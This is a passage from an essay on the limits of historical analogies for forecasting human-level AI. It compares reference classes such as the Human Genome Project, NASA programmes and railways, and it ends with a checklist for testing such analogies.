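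The misread column records how each forecaster arrived at a date, and one of its eight categories is "outside view", so it could have been useful here. Armstrong and Sotala do not report how that category did, and they could not have said which of its dates were right. Most of their own examples of the outside view are attempts to fit AI into a general trend, not comparisons with a single science.

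More recent evidence suggests that experts now make the opposite mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert in its regular surveys is substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters can check their benchmark predictions within months, so this is a fairer test than most. But someone can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about when human-level AI will arrive.

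### Why dates of discovery are hard to test

A proper test would need far more cases than history provides. If one method is right 32% of the time and another 46%, as in the conflict experiment, a study needs about 190 independent forecasts by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Green and Armstrong had around a hundred for each, but on only eight conflicts. Major discoveries for which somebody wrote down a dated forecast by analogy are much rarer than conflicts such as strikes, and a fifty-year forecast can take up to fifty years to check.

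Many forecasts also lack a clear end point. Armstrong and Sotala contrast Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040. A reader has to study Schmidhuber's paper closely to find out what would count as an Omega point.

Choosing a reference class causes the most trouble, because people can pick one that gives the answer they already want. Green and Armstrong suspect that most people look for an analogy that supports their forecast and stop when they find it. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, the port officials thought was most similar. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe.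 In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Even careful people choose different reference classes for AI. Kurzweil groups it with computer chips and hard disks, whose performance has grown exponentially, and expects AI to improve exponentially too. The economist Robin Hanson groups it with the great economic revolutions of the past, and infers from their timing that another is due. McCarthy grouped it with difficult sciences, and Dreyfus with alchemy. AI has something in common with all of these. Kahneman's colleague didn't face this problem, because nobody would have disputed that other curriculum projects were the right comparison.

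A forecaster's hopes can bias her choice of reference class, even though the outside view is meant to keep them out of the forecast. Davidson's use of several classes reduces this bias, and so would choosing the classes before looking up any timelines. Forecasters would still have to judge which similarities matter, which requires knowing something about AI itself.

Armstrong and Sotala also propose checking whether an argument would still work if history had gone slightly differently. They concluded that Hanson's timing of revolutions conflicts with many plausible views of why they happened when they did. By contrast, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

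The time from Mendel to the genetic code is a poor measure of how hard heredity was to understand, because its length is partly an accident. Biologists ignored Garrod's 1909 work on enzymes for thirty years. If they had followed it up, the code might have come sooner, even though the problem would have been just as hard.

### The railroad and the space programme

The historian Bruce Mazlish tried to turn such comparisons into a method in 1965. He edited *The Railroad and the Space Program*, in which scholars studied how railways had changed American society to consider what space travel might do. McCray (2012), in *One Giant Leap?*, calls Mazlish's opening essay on historical analogy "a great chestnut on analogical reasoning". McCray himself thinks analogies suggest possibilities but don't prove anything.

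Mazlish's book was about the effects of an invention, not how long one takes. Its main contribution to method was to have specialists study the past case before anyone drew lessons from it. This was sensible, because common beliefs about the past case may be wrong. The economic historian Robert Fogel, who wrote one of the chapters, had argued a year earlier that railways added much less to the American economy than people believed, since canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight. If Fogel was right, anyone who expected spaceflight to transform the economy "as the railways did" was mistaken about railways.

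The comparison between railways and spaceflight held up better for satellites than for carrying people. *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce* (NASA, 2015) describes how satellites that relay telephone calls and television grew into an industry worth billions. John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who clashed with McCarthy in 1961, had estimated in the mid-1950s that such a satellite would be worth a billion dollars. Carrying people was much less successful. In the 1970s NASA projected more than 24 Space Shuttle flights a year, but the Shuttle had made only 24 in total by January 1986. It probably mattered that satellites, like railways, met an existing demand. Customers were already paying to send messages over long distances, but few had any reason to go into orbit.

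NASA officials had also relied on an analogy. After the Moon landings, they expected any major goal a president set to bring broad support and enough money, as had happened with Apollo. Apollo was the most similar case available, but its support and funding had depended on a political crisis that did not last. President George H. W. Bush announced a new exploration programme in 1989, and it had collapsed by the early 1990s. His son's 2004 plan to return people to the Moon by 2020 also collapsed.

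### A procedure for checking an analogy

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who meets a historical analogy about AI, or is tempted to make one:

1. *Name the claim.* Decide whether the analogy is supposed to show that something is possible, how long it will take, or that nobody can know.
2. *Fix both end points.* Say which events start and finish the past interval, and which events correspond to them in AI, before calculating anything.
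3. *List rival cases, including failures.* Look for cases that point the other way, and for similar efforts that never succeeded.
4. *Compare the inputs.* Ask whether the people, money, methods and missing ideas that set the pace then also set it now.
5. *State a range.* Give the earliest and latest dates that reasonable choices produce, and say what would have to be true for the range to apply.

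Stanford GSB's *Tapping Into the Incomparable Power of a Good Analogy* recommends something close to the fourth step for business. Investors might expect Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, to succeed because Tripadvisor did. The article advises listing the premises the two companies share and comparing them one at a time, which is "where promising analogies sometimes die".

### The Human Genome Project

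Suppose someone argues that a large public project could build human-level AI in 13 years, because the Human Genome Project took 13 years to read the three billion letters of human DNA. This claim is an estimate of how long the work will take, so it needs much more support than a claim that such a project could succeed.

The Human Genome Project's 13 years run from its official start in 1990 to the announcement in 2003 that it was complete. But researchers had released a draft in 2000, and about 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003. A separate group filled in the rest in 2022. The project also depended on a method of reading DNA that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Depending on the endpoint, the work took 10, 13 or 32 years counting from 1990, or 23, 26 or 45 years counting from 1977.

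The project finished two years ahead of its original schedule, which makes it an unusual choice. Japan's Fifth Generation project is closer in aim. It was a ten-year plan, announced in 1981, to build intelligent computers, and ended without producing any. The space station that President Reagan proposed in 1984 was built, but its projected cost more than tripled within five years and its first crew didn't arrive until 2000.

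The inputs differ even more. In 1990 the genome researchers had a method that worked, knew roughly how many letters they had to read, and could count how many they had finished. Armstrong and Sotala call such work "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which requires a new idea. They think people are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take but bad at predicting insight. Nobody has a similar count of what remains to be done in AI, or knows whether more of the present work would be enough.

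If building human-level AI is now mostly laborious work with known methods, the genome comparison therefore gives a range of 10 to 45 years. A project that began in 2027 would finish between 2037 and 2072. If the project still needs a new idea, the comparison gives no upper limit. It would be much better suited to a plan to map every connection in a mouse's brain, because researchers already know how to trace the connections and how much tissue there is to cover.
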